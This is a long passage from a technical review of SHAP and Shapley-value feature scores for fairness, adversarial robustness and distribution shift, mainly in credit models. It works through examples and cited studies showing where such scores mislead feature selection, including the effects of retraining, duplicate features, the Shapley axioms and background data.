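As a further check, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues adjusted the model's decisions to satisfy equalized odds and ran the test again. The gap fell to 0.047, and neither the gap nor any feature's contribution differed significantly from zero.

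The test holds the training data fixed, so its intervals reflect only the randomness in the test data. A new training sample could produce a different model with different scores. The spread across Pelegrina and colleagues' five folds captures some of that variation, but without a formal test.

### Choosing a score

| Method | Cost | Protected data needed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-difference SHAP | One trained model | Group of each person scored | How much each feature adds to the gap in this model's average output |
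| Fairness game, fixed model | One trained model, but many more predictions for some measures | The same, plus true outcomes for equalized odds | How much each feature adds to a chosen measure in this model |
| Fairness game, retrained | $2^m - 1$ models per fold | The same | How much a feature adds to unfairness on average when models are trained with it |
| Two-stage test | Doubles with each feature, or grows in proportion with the Equal Surplus value | The same, with enough cases in each group | Whether a feature's contribution to the gap could be due to chance |

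All of these methods require known or estimated group membership, but none requires the protected attribute as an input to the model. This suits US lenders whose compliance staff may have such data, or estimates of it, while their model builders do not. The model builders can compute SHAP values for each applicant, and the compliance staff can then compare them between groups. If the lender has only estimates of race, errors in those estimates affect every feature's score.

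The two-stage test also needs enough people with the relevant outcome in each group. In the Census Income test data, 501 women earned over $50,000, compared with 2,862 men, and the estimated true positive rate for women had 5.7 times the variance of the rate for men. A lender with few minority applicants may find that no feature's contribution is significant even if its model is unfair.

For a model with hundreds of features, the fixed-model scores are the only practical place to start. A lender can use them to find the few features that contribute most to the gap. It can then retrain the model without each of these features, and without each group of overlapping ones, to measure how the gap and the accuracy change.

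## Scoring features by their effect on robustness

A lender can score features for robustness as it does for fairness, by choosing a measure, treating it as the payoff, and dividing it among the features. The right payoff depends on whether the lender wants a larger output margin, decisions that stay the same when inputs are altered, or performance that carries over to new applicants. Researchers have mainly combined SHAP values with the margin, which takes the least computation of these measures but is also the least informative.

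### Output margin

Sharma and colleagues measure robustness by the output margin:

$$\text{margin} = |\delta - y|$$

Here $\delta$ is the decision threshold and $y$ is the predicted probability. The formula needs only predictions, which a lender already has, and doesn't require true outcomes, knowledge of the model's internals or a simulated attack. It also combines easily with SHAP values. Subtracting a feature's SHAP value from a prediction gives a rough estimate of the prediction without that feature, and one more subtraction gives the new margin.

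In the example of the four loan applicants, the average margin at a threshold of 0.50 is 0.15. Subtracting the SHAP values of late payments changes the scores to 0.50, 0.54, 0.62 and 0.66, and the average margin falls to 0.08. Subtracting the SHAP values of income instead lowers the average margin to 0.10. Late payments add 0.07 to the average margin and income adds 0.05. Mean absolute SHAP ranks the two features in the same order. A feature that changes predictions a lot often moves them away from the threshold, so a margin score may add little information beyond ordinary importance scores.

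The larger problem is that the margin depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a model's log-odds of repayment (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of repayment to that of default) are 0.04 for every $1,000 of income above $40,000. An applicant who earns $50,000 has log-odds of 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.60 and a margin of 0.10. Doubling all the model's log-odds raises the probability to 0.69 and nearly doubles the margin to 0.19. But both models refuse the applicant only if the recorded income falls below $40,000, so it still takes a $10,000 change to flip the decision.

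A feature set can therefore have a larger margin just because the model trained on it makes more extreme predictions. The margin also does not depend on whether a prediction is right, so a future defaulter with a predicted repayment probability of 0.95 counts as a very robust case. Sharma and colleagues call their measure adversarial robustness, but they did not attack any of their models. The larger margins they found for some feature sets do not show that those models are harder to attack successfully.

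### Altered inputs

A more direct measure is the smallest change to the inputs that flips the decision. For a linear model, it has a simple formula. Suppose the model approves an applicant when

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b > 0$$

where $w$ contains the weights and all features are on the same scale. Changing the inputs by $d$ changes the score by $w \cdot d$, so a change that reaches the boundary must satisfy $w \cdot d = -f(x)$. A change of a given length has the most effect when it is proportional to the weights, and its effect is then its length times $\lVert w \rVert$, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The distance to the boundary is therefore

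$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If a model has four features with weights of 1, $\lVert w \rVert$ is 2, and an applicant with a score of 2 is at distance 1 from the boundary. If it has a single feature with a weight of 4, the distance is 0.5. The distance can shrink this way when a team keeps only one of four nearly identical features. The retrained model puts all the weight on that feature and makes almost the same predictions, but a smaller change can flip them.

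The comparison also depends on how the analyst measures a change:

| Size of the smallest change that flips the decision | Four weights of 1 | One weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the changes to all features | 2 | 0.5 |
| Largest change to any one feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The smaller model is more fragile if altering each feature takes the attacker effort, but it is no more fragile by the last measure, which is appropriate for an attacker who can alter every feature slightly with no extra effort.

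Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, built this effort into feature selection. They looked for the feature set $\theta$ that maximises

$$G(\theta) + \lambda S(\theta)$$

where $G$ is accuracy on ordinary data, $S$ is the average smallest change that gets a malicious item past the classifier, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Their method adds or drops one feature at a time and simulates attacks on each candidate model.

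They first tested it on a spam filter whose 500 features recorded which words an email contained. Each of five runs used 2,500 emails for training and 2,500 for testing. With 100 to 400 words selected, the filter performed about as well on unaltered email as one built by ordinary selection. When the simulated spammer could change up to 20 words, the filter caught significantly more spam than the ordinary one. With either approach, though, 20 changes could be enough to evade detection almost every time.

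The second test was on detecting malicious PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords as features. An attacker can add keywords to a file but cannot easily remove them without breaking it. The method mainly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files, because adding more of them does not make a file look legitimate. Detection under attack was better on average in most cases, but few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the model exactly. A lender could apply the same idea by preferring features that applicants cannot easily change in their own favour.

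Zhang and colleagues tested whether models with evenly spread weights are harder to evade, as the four-weight example suggests. Across 200 linear classifiers, they found almost no correlation between the evenness of the weights and the number of changes needed to evade detection. They suggest that evenness fails as a measure because it ignores how the data are distributed. Simulating attacks on every candidate model is slow, but they knew of no other way to estimate this kind of security.

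One study has tested feature attributions, the family of scores that includes SHAP values, in this way. In *Robusta*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a program to add features one at a time, rewarding it for accuracy on both clean and noisy inputs. The program chose among features that ranked highly on several scores. Some of these scores used integrated gradients, a method that, like SHAP, divides a change in a model's output among its features. The researchers applied it to the change caused by an attack, so a feature scored well if the attack changed the output little through that feature.

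The experiments tested the selected features on two image data sets, one audio data set and SpamBase, which is the closest of the four to the tabular data that lenders use. The altered inputs were prepared with a separately trained copy of the model.

| Selection method on SpamBase | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability selection | 91.7% | 18.1% |
| LASSO | 80.1% | 55.4% |
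| Concrete autoencoder (a neural network that selects features) | 80.4% | 49.7% |
| Robusta | 77.3% | 68.0% |

Stability selection keeps the features that a method repeatedly chooses on resampled data. It had the best accuracy on clean inputs and by far the worst under attack, so consistently chosen features can still be easy to exploit. Robusta selected only about four features, which shows that a small set can be relatively robust if it contains the right ones. However, its accuracy on clean inputs was 14 percentage points lower than stability selection's. Because the program combined several scores, the result does not show how much the attributions contributed.

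Ordinary SHAP values would be a poor replacement for the attack-based scores in these studies. In the earlier linear credit score, an applicant with two late payments, the average number, has a SHAP value of zero for that feature. One more late payment would still lower the credit score by 0.06, as it would for anyone else. A robustness score has to measure how fast the output changes with a feature and how easily someone can alter that feature.

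The change in a SHAP value under attack comes closer. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, average it over cases:

$$\Delta\phi_j = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\phi_j(x') - \phi_j(x)\bigr|$$

where $x'$ is the altered version of $x$. In a linear model with fixed background data, this is the size of the feature's weight times the average change to the feature, so it covers both sensitivity and the attacker's reach.

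Rajhans and Khawarey computed these scores for a neural network that detects phishing websites from 30 features. A simple one-step attack cut its accuracy from 0.91 to 0.30. The scores were highest for features that describe redirecting links and content loaded from other sites. The researchers did not remove these features and retrain the network, so it is unknown whether doing so would have helped.

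The scores also depend on the quality of the attack. An iterative attack, which should do at least as much damage, left accuracy at 0.72. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to how the attack keeps changes within a limit, but a simpler explanation is that its ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the 0.3 allowed.

Adding altered examples to the training data did improve robustness. For the one-step attack, average accuracy over a range of attack strengths rose from 0.61 to 0.71, while clean accuracy fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. A team that considers dropping features for robustness should compare the result with this option.

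Realistic attacks on tabular data must also respect the links between features. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for such attacks, criticises earlier methods for ignoring these links. For example, changing the amount borrowed in a loan application also changes the monthly payment. A score computed by altering one feature at a time can therefore overstate some risks and miss others. Switching to a newer type of model does not easily solve the problem, since *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were vulnerable, including large pre-trained ones.

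SHAP values have worked better for detecting attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) used unusual patterns of SHAP values to flag altered inputs, with F1 scores above 0.99 against two kinds of attack. (The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) This method protects a model without changing its features. No published study appears to have selected features by their SHAP values and then attacked the retrained model.

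### New populations

A feature can be important in training because of a pattern that does not hold elsewhere. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit model in which home ownership predicts default because of regional economic conditions. Ordinary feature selection keeps home ownership, and the model fails in markets without that pattern.

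Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models to detect attacks on one industrial computer network and tested them on two others without retraining. The F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.18–0.28 on one of the new networks and 0.09–0.13 on the other.

SHAP values helped explain the collapse. The five most important features all described ports, the numbers that direct network traffic to particular services. These features accounted for 83% of total importance in a decision tree and 73% in a neural network. The tree's top feature, a missing destination port, occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic in the training data but only 0.42% and 0.09% in the new networks.

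Hakim and colleagues had expected trouble with ports and had already replaced the exact numbers with four broad categories, but the models relied on the categories instead. The researchers did not retrain the models without the port features, and the second network's data also lacked four of the 16 features, so the ports may not explain the whole decline there. The SHAP values showed only that the models relied on ports, and it took data from the new networks to show that this reliance would fail.

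The same study suggests that robustness to altered inputs and robustness to new populations are separate properties. The two models that did best on the first new network lost the most accuracy under attack: their accuracy fell by 0.88, to 0.06. The decision tree did worst on that network but lost only about 0.45 under attack. The attack test used a single sample of 100 cases per model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

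#### Comparing SHAP values between populations

An analyst could look for features that depend on a coincidence by comparing their SHAP values across regions or years. Whether this works depends on which quantity the SHAP values divide among the features. Suppose a lender trains a model in region A with home ownership as its only feature. Half of the applicants in region A own a home, as do half of those in region B. The model predicts a repayment probability of 0.90 for owners and 0.70 for everyone else, so its average prediction is 0.80.

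| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who repay | 90% | 80% |
| Non-owners who repay | 70% | 80% |
| Mean absolute SHAP of home ownership | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reduction in mean squared error, compared with predicting 0.80 for everyone | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The SHAP values of the predictions are identical in the two regions because the model and the mix of applicants are the same. Dividing the model's error among the features instead shows that home ownership improves predictions in region A and worsens them in region B. This loss-based score is the relevant one for robustness, but it requires true outcomes from both regions.

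The signs of such scores matter. *Feature Reduction in Random Forests with SHAP-Based Importance Scores*, by Plechta, describes a score that divides accuracy among the features but then averages its absolute values, so a feature that consistently makes predictions worse would look as important as one that makes them better.

Comparing the SHAP values of predictions is still useful when outcomes are not yet available. *Explanation Shift* (2023) simulated two features whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.2 while the distribution of each feature stayed the same. Tests on single features did not detect the shift, but the distributions of SHAP values changed. This works only if the two features interact in the model. In a linear model with fixed background data, each SHAP value depends on one feature alone, so its distribution would not change.

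*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports that this kind of comparison detected input changes better than the best alternatives tested. It also states that the method cannot predict a loss of performance or detect a changed relationship between features and outcomes, as in Region B.

The analyst should also use the same model and background data for every population. *VARSHAP* (2025) shows that changing the data for one group of cases can also change the SHAP values of a case far from that group. If the background data differs between two regions, a difference in their SHAP values may come from that data rather than from how the feature works in each region.

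Some researchers compare feature rankings instead of SHAP values. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) did so for a model of gene activity. The ranking stayed the same between two cell types, where the model transferred well, and was less consistent between day 2 and day 7 of an experiment. But the model had only two features, so the rankings could easily agree by chance.

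*RoSHAP* (2026) instead addresses stability across random resamples of one data set. It scores each feature by the whole distribution of its SHAP values over those resamples, so the ranking depends less on which sample was drawn. This would not expose the problem with home ownership, because home ownership predicts repayment in nearly every resample from region A.

Loss-based scores can also be estimated for a population without known outcomes, under the strong assumption that similar people have similar outcomes in the training population and the new one. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new population, then divides the model's performance on the weighted cases among the features. This corrects only for a different mix of people. In the example, both regions have the same mix of owners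 and non-owners, so the weights would change nothing and home ownership would still appear to help in region B.

#### Selecting features for new populations

None of these comparisons has led to a published test in which researchers selected features by how their SHAP scores differ between populations, retrained the model and tried it on another population. Plechta concludes that a small, diverse set of features makes a model more reliable when the data shift, but the experiments used only random 80/20 splits of the same data. On company bankruptcy data, cutting 95 features to six changed accuracy from 96.7% to 97.0%, and a single feature gave 96.5%. These results show that many features in that data set were redundant, but they are not evidence of how the model would perform on a new population.

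Researchers have tested selection on shifted data with other scores. Malarkkan and colleagues divide the training data into environments, such as regions, and look for the feature set $s$ that minimises

$$U(s) = \bar{\ell}(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\bigl(\ell_e(s)\bigr)$$

where $\ell_e(s)$ is the prediction error in environment $e$ and $\bar{\ell}(s)$ is the average over environments. A feature set does well if its error is low everywhere. Malarkkan and colleagues report better performance on shifted data than selection methods based on sparsity, decision trees or stability.

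The variance term can miss a feature whose relationship with the outcome changes between environments, because the method trains a separate model in each one. Suppose home owners repay more often than other borrowers in one region and less often in another, by the same amount. Each region's model would learn the local pattern and have the same low error, so home ownership would look stable, even though a single model for both regions would fail. Malarkkan and colleagues therefore add a second score, which favours features whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every environment.

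A model that keeps every feature is a harder baseline for any such selection to beat. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) selected features that have a causal influence on the outcome, since causal relationships should hold in more places than coincidences. In every task, models with all the features were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, both on familiar data and in new domains. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved from familiar data to new domains. Algorithms that automatically search for causal features did no better than the researchers' own selection.

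*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for such results. The available data often cannot show which features have a stable relationship with the outcome, and the stable features may predict poorly. For example, a skin cancer model that uses only causes of the disease would still work in a population with different skin tones, but it would ignore informative symptoms. Kostin and colleagues find that knowing which features are stable helps most when the populations differ greatly.

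They also study how a team can use a few known outcomes from the new population to choose between candidate feature sets. For linear regression, they prove that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in squared error between the best candidate and its rivals. Ordinary cross-validation may need a number proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.01 takes about 100 cases with the best method and up to 10,000 with cross-validation. A lender entering a new region can therefore use its first repaid and defaulted loans to rule out a feature set that fails badly there, but it will need many more to choose between two that perform almost equally well.

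## What a SHAP score says about dropping a feature

A lender that drops the features with the worst scores for unfairness or fragility assumes that a feature's score predicts the effect of dropping it. SHAP values come close to predicting that effect only if the model stays the same, but lenders nearly always train a new model after dropping a feature.

### Fixed-model and retrained removal

Fixed-model removal, as in the earlier credit score with three features, replaces the feature's values but keeps the trained model. In retrained removal, the analyst deletes the feature and trains a new model on the remaining features. The new model can compensate by relying more on those features. SHAP runs only the existing model, so it cannot show how a new model would use them.

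Suppose features A and B are exact duplicates, such as the same debt figure from two credit bureaus. A model with either feature produces a parity gap of 0.20 between two groups, and a model with neither produces no gap.

| How the lender computes the scores | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted gap without A | Gap after retraining without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, model uses only A | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
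| SHAP, model uses A and B equally | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shapley values with every subset retrained | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If the model uses only A, SHAP attributes the whole gap to A, and the lender expects to close the gap by dropping A. But the retrained model uses B instead, and the gap is still 0.20. B's score is just as misleading, because a lender that trusts it will assume B is harmless and keep it.

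Retraining on every subset does not solve the problem either, because the two features split the credit, as marital status and relationship do in the Adult data. Each feature scores 0.10, but only dropping both closes the gap.

Features that overlap in part cause a similar error. Suppose least squares sets the weights of a linear score with standardised features. If the lender drops feature 1 and retrains, the weight of a correlated feature 2 changes from $\beta_2$ to

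$$\beta_2 + r\,\beta_1$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two, and neither is correlated with any other feature. In the earlier credit score, income had a weight of 0.6, tenure 0.3 and region −0.2. Suppose tenure is unrelated to the other features, while incomes tend to be lower in regions with more defaults.

| Feature dropped | Gap with the model fixed | Gap after retraining, $r = -0.5$ | Gap after retraining, $r = -0.8$ |
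|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Income | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.24 |
| Tenure | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Region | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.20 |

Dropping income narrows the gap by far the most if the model stays fixed. But income and region have a correlation of −0.8, so retraining without income changes the weight of region from −0.2 to −0.68 and leaves the gap slightly wider than before. Dropping region would have been better. The fixed-model figure is right only for tenure, which has no correlated feature to take its place.

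Sharma and colleagues measured this kind of error on the Home Credit loan data. They subtracted one feature's SHAP values from a model's predictions, calculated the AUC of the result, and compared it with the AUC of a model retrained without that feature. The estimate from subtraction was always too low, because the retrained model relied on another feature from the same correlated group instead. Subtracting the SHAP values of a whole group gave a closer estimate, so they group correlated features before ranking them. They report a similar pattern for fairness and robustness but show only the results for AUC.

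Even for a fixed model, a SHAP value is not exactly the effect of removal. Taking feature $i$ out of the full set changes the output by

$$v(F) - v(F \setminus \{i\})$$

The change in a model's output when one feature is removed and the rest are kept is only one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages. The two quantities are equal in a linear model with interventional values, but they can differ when features interact. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues, considers a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. With two features at 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each feature receives a SHAP value of 5, even though one input is ten times as large as the other. Replacing either feature with values from the background data lowers the average output to 0, a drop of 10.

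Kumar and colleagues list several questions that data scientists want to answer with SHAP, including whether a model would be more accurate without a certain feature. They conclude that Shapley values may help guide an investigation of this question but do not clearly answer it.

### Why the axioms do not justify selection

Fryer and colleagues use two small games to show that the Shapley value can be misleading even when its payoff is exactly what a team wants to maximise.

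In the taxicab game, three passengers live along one route, and the fare depends only on which passenger in the taxi lives farthest away. The fare is 3 to the first home, 7 to the second, and 10 to the third. Passenger 1 adds 3 when first to join and nothing otherwise, so their Shapley value is 1. Passenger 2 adds 7 when first to join, 4 when only passenger 1 is already in the taxi, and nothing otherwise, so their value is 3. Passenger 3's value is 6.

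The driver would earn the full 10 from passenger 3 alone. If the passengers were features, the best model would use only the third, yet the other two receive 40% of the credit. A team that keeps every feature with a score of at least 1 would keep all three. Fryer and colleagues reproduced the problem with data in which the outcome is the largest of three variables, with averages of 5, 10 and 20, plus noise. Using the third alone gave the full payoff of 546, but the Shapley values were 70, 151 and 325.

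In the secret-holder game, even the ranking is wrong. Players 2 and 3 each earn 7 alone, and together they still earn 7 in total. Player 1 earns nothing alone but raises the total to 10 when added to either or both of them.

| Player | Adds when first | Adds when second | Adds when last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 after player 1, 0 after player 3 | 0 | 4 |
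| 3 | 7 | 10 after player 1, 0 after player 2 | 0 | 4 |

The top two players, 2 and 3, score 7 together, while either of them scores 10 with player 1. In a credit model, players 2 and 3 could be two records of an applicant's income, and player 1 could be the currency. The currency predicts nothing alone, but it is needed to interpret the income.

The axioms do not prevent these errors because they describe a different task:

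- Efficiency divides the payoff of the full set, whereas feature selection looks for a smaller set that may do better. If the payoff includes a penalty for each feature, the full set can earn less than one of its subsets.
- Symmetry gives duplicates equal scores, although a model needs only one of them.
- The null player axiom guarantees that a useless player scores zero. It does not guarantee that a player with a low score is useless, or that a player with a high score is necessary.

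The averaging is also a problem because it gives every coalition size equal weight. With three features, a third of each score comes from how well the feature does alone, even if nobody plans to use a one-feature model. A feature's performance in poor models may be a poor guide to its value in the best one. Exact Shapley values also require the payoff of every subset, as Fryer and colleagues point out, so anyone who can compute them can already pick the best subset directly from the payoffs.

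They conclude that whether the Shapley value is useful for selecting features depends on the payoff and on how the analyst treats missing features, and that a team has to justify these choices for its own task. They point to alternatives in game theory, such as a rule that gives zero to every player who is not essential.

Kumar and colleagues cite a game theory textbook that calls the additivity axiom "mathematically convenient" and much less innocent than the others. Without it, other ways of dividing the payoff would also satisfy the remaining axioms. Additivity suits models that add up separate effects but is harder to defend for models in which features work only in combination.

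### Scores based on prediction error

Loss-based scores, like the one in the home ownership example, use the true outcomes that mean absolute SHAP ignores. One such score is SAGE, short for "Shapley Additive Global importancE", which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020. Its payoff is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f_{\varnothing}, Y)] - \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f_S(X), Y)]$$

where $Y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ is the prediction error, and $f_S$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known.

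Fryer and colleagues compared the two scores on simulated data, where they knew which features a model needed. In their first simulation, the outcome was the sum of three independent causes plus noise. A fourth variable was the same sum plus separate noise of equal size, so it gave no extra information to a model that had all three causes. They generated a million cases and trained a set of boosted trees.

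| Score | Redundant variable | Each true cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| SAGE | 1 | 4 |

A team that keeps the top three features by mean absolute SHAP would keep the redundant variable and drop one of the causes. The best possible model with those features explains about 63% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 75% for the three causes. SAGE ranks the features correctly.

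The way boosted trees learn probably contributes to the error. They choose one split at a time, which favors the redundant variable because its correlation with the outcome is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for each cause. A linear regression on a million cases would give the redundant variable almost no weight, so its SHAP values would be close to zero.

In another simulation, one variable influenced two others, and only those two affected the outcome directly, which made the first unnecessary. Mean absolute SHAP was 1.43 for the unnecessary variable and 0.50 and 0.40 for the other two. The SAGE values were 0.0003 for the unnecessary variable and about 0.08 for each of the others. When Fryer and colleagues varied the strength of the links between the variables, the SHAP ranking was wrong mainly when those links were strong.

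SAGE failed on data built like the secret-holder game. It scored the secret holder at 4.6, below the other two features at 5.8 and 5.9, although both of the best pairs included the secret holder. Mean absolute SHAP also ranked the secret holder last. Overall, SAGE passed two of the three tests and mean absolute SHAP passed none.

Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, provide further evidence for SAGE. They created data with six relevant features and drew 100 random resamples. When the smaller class had 200 cases per feature, SAGE usually found all six for a boosted-tree model, as did Shapley effects, which divide the variance of the model's output among the features. Mean absolute SHAP rarely found all six. When the smaller class had 100 cases per feature, all three methods almost always missed at least one.

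These mistakes had little practical effect in this test, because every method had an average AUC of 1.0. A model can therefore predict well even when the selection method doesn't find the right features. Wallsberger and colleagues also tested logistic regression, where a direct search for the best subset found the correct features most often when there were enough data. They used only four synthetic data sets, so the results may not carry over to credit data with many correlated features.

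SAGE also describes a fixed model. If a model uses feature A and ignores its duplicate B, interventional SAGE gives B a score of zero, and the scores don't show that B could replace A after retraining.

### Credit for features the model never uses

If the model uses only A, conditional SHAP still gives A and B scores of 0.10 each, just as it credited body mass index in the mortality model. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is an exception because it cannot credit features outside the model. As Kumar and colleagues point out, decision trees contain no information about those features.

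The credit for B is an error if the model stays fixed, since deleting B changes no prediction. If the model will be retrained, the credit is a useful warning that a model retrained without A would use B instead. Researchers disagree about which matters more. Kumar and colleagues report that Merrick and Taly consider credit for an unused feature paradoxical, while Adler and colleagues want to measure indirect influence because it can expose proxies for race.

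*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes the choice of SHAP version as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Defenders of the interventional version value its causal interpretation, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), and the most common software uses this version.

A redundant feature can also change how conditional SHAP ranks the others. Suppose knowing feature A alone raises a model's expected output for one applicant by 6 points, knowing B alone raises it by 7, and knowing both raises it by 10. An analyst then adds C, an exact copy of B, to the features being scored.

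| Features scored | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.5 | 5.5 | – |
| A, B and C | 4 | 3 | 3 |

B ranks above A in the two-feature analysis and below it in the three-feature analysis, although the predictions are the same. Kumar and colleagues, who derived the general formulas, warn that two fairness audits of one model could therefore produce different figures. They discuss a remedy by Frye and colleagues that uses causal knowledge. If C is known to result from B, B is added before C in every order, and C gets a score of zero. The scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about causes, which Kumar and colleagues regard as a serious limitation.

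*Explainable AI needs formalization* makes the separate objection that both versions of SHAP credit suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose repayment depends on what an applicant's income can buy, and the local cost of living is unrelated to repayment. A model that uses only income in dollars will overestimate how likely applicants in expensive cities are to repay. Adding the cost of living corrects this, so the cost of living receives a non-zero SHAP value.

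The credit SHAP gives to the cost of living is a problem for someone who wants to learn what causes default, but it is appropriate for feature selection because dropping that feature would make the model less accurate. A filter method that ranks features by their correlation with repayment would discard the cost of living.

### Background data and rankings

Changing the background data can reverse a feature ranking even if the model and the applicants stay the same. Late payments ranked above income for the four loan applicants when the background data had an average income of 50. Suppose the lender instead compares the same applicants with a wealthier group that has an average income of 80 and the same average number of late payments.

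| Background data | Income | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Average income 50 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Average income 80 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Income now ranks first because every applicant earns less than the new average. But removing income from this model has almost the same effect as before. Setting everyone's income to 80 instead of 50 shifts all four scores by the same amount, so the applicants end up in the same order.

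Vellaichamy, Sharma and colleagues (2024) report in *Context-aware SHAP for responsible feature selection* that changing the background data reversed the SHAP ranking of two features in a classifier that should need only the first. With all the data as background, the first feature scored 0 and the second scored $5.45 \times 10^{-17}$. With only correctly classified cases from one class as background, they scored 4.613 and 0.785.

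The result is weaker than it looks because the first pair of scores is tied. Their difference of $5.45 \times 10^{-17}$ is a rounding error. The two scores also can't both be mean absolute SHAP values of a working classifier, because if every SHAP value were zero, the model would give every case the same output. They look more like averages of signed values, which cancel out in a two-feature model when the same data are used as both the cases and the background.

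Vellaichamy and colleagues are right that the choice of background data affects the ranking, so they choose different background data for accuracy, fairness and robustness. A lender that wants an ordinary importance ranking should take its background data from the population it will score. It should also check whether the features near the cut-off change order when it uses another background sample.

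### Scores of zero

A feature with a mean absolute SHAP value of zero can be unsafe to drop, even from a fixed model. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove this in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. In their example, all the data points lie on a ring in the plane of two features. The output clearly depends on the first feature, but that feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring.

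This is possible because interventional SHAP mixes values from different cases and so runs the model on points outside the ring. The researchers chose the outputs at those points so that the contributions cancel. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exact cancellation, but a developer can deliberately exploit the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial cases that KernelSHAP creates. A protected attribute can therefore have a SHAP value close to zero in a model that uses it.

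Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a simple repair. The analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, which breaks the links between features, and then calculates mean absolute SHAP on the shuffled data. If the true score on the shuffled distribution is zero, the model does not depend on the feature. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, they also prove a guarantee for small scores. If the score is at most $\varepsilon$, some function that does not use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below

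$$d^2 \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the number of features. A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for its sampling error.

The guarantee is weak for models with many features. With ten features, a score of 0.0001 ensures an error below 0.01. With the 466 features that Sharma and colleagues had after processing the Home Credit data, the score would have to be below about 0.00000005 to ensure the same. The error is also an average over the shuffled data, which include many combinations of feature values that no real applicant has.

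If a feature's score is truly zero on the shuffled data, the lender can drop it without losing accuracy, because the existing model already works without it. But the feature could still be harmful in a later model. If the lender first drops A and retrains, the duplicate B that scored zero becomes the source of the gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend their repair for teams that already use SHAP to discard features, and acknowledge that better selection methods exist.

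### Objections to SHAP as an explanation

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that even exact SHAP values can mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that they can give the top rank to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and a low rank to a relevant one. By their definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values, when held fixed, guarantee the prediction.

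*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features that are each 0 or 1, where all four combinations are equally likely. The paper calculates the SHAP values for the first row below, and the same formula gives the values for the other rows.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output | SHAP value of feature 1 | SHAP value of feature 2 |
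|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | | | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the first row, feature 1 is 1, which guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of feature 2. Yet feature 1 has a SHAP value of zero and feature 2 has 0.25. Feature 1's value is zero because two contributions cancel. Learning feature 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after feature 2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1.

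This is a good reason not to tell an applicant that feature 1 played no part in the decision. It is weaker evidence against using SHAP to select features, which relies on averages over many cases. Here mean absolute SHAP ranks feature 2 first, which is the right feature to keep if the model can have only one. The best model with only feature 2 has a mean squared error of 0.31, compared with 0.50 with only feature 1.

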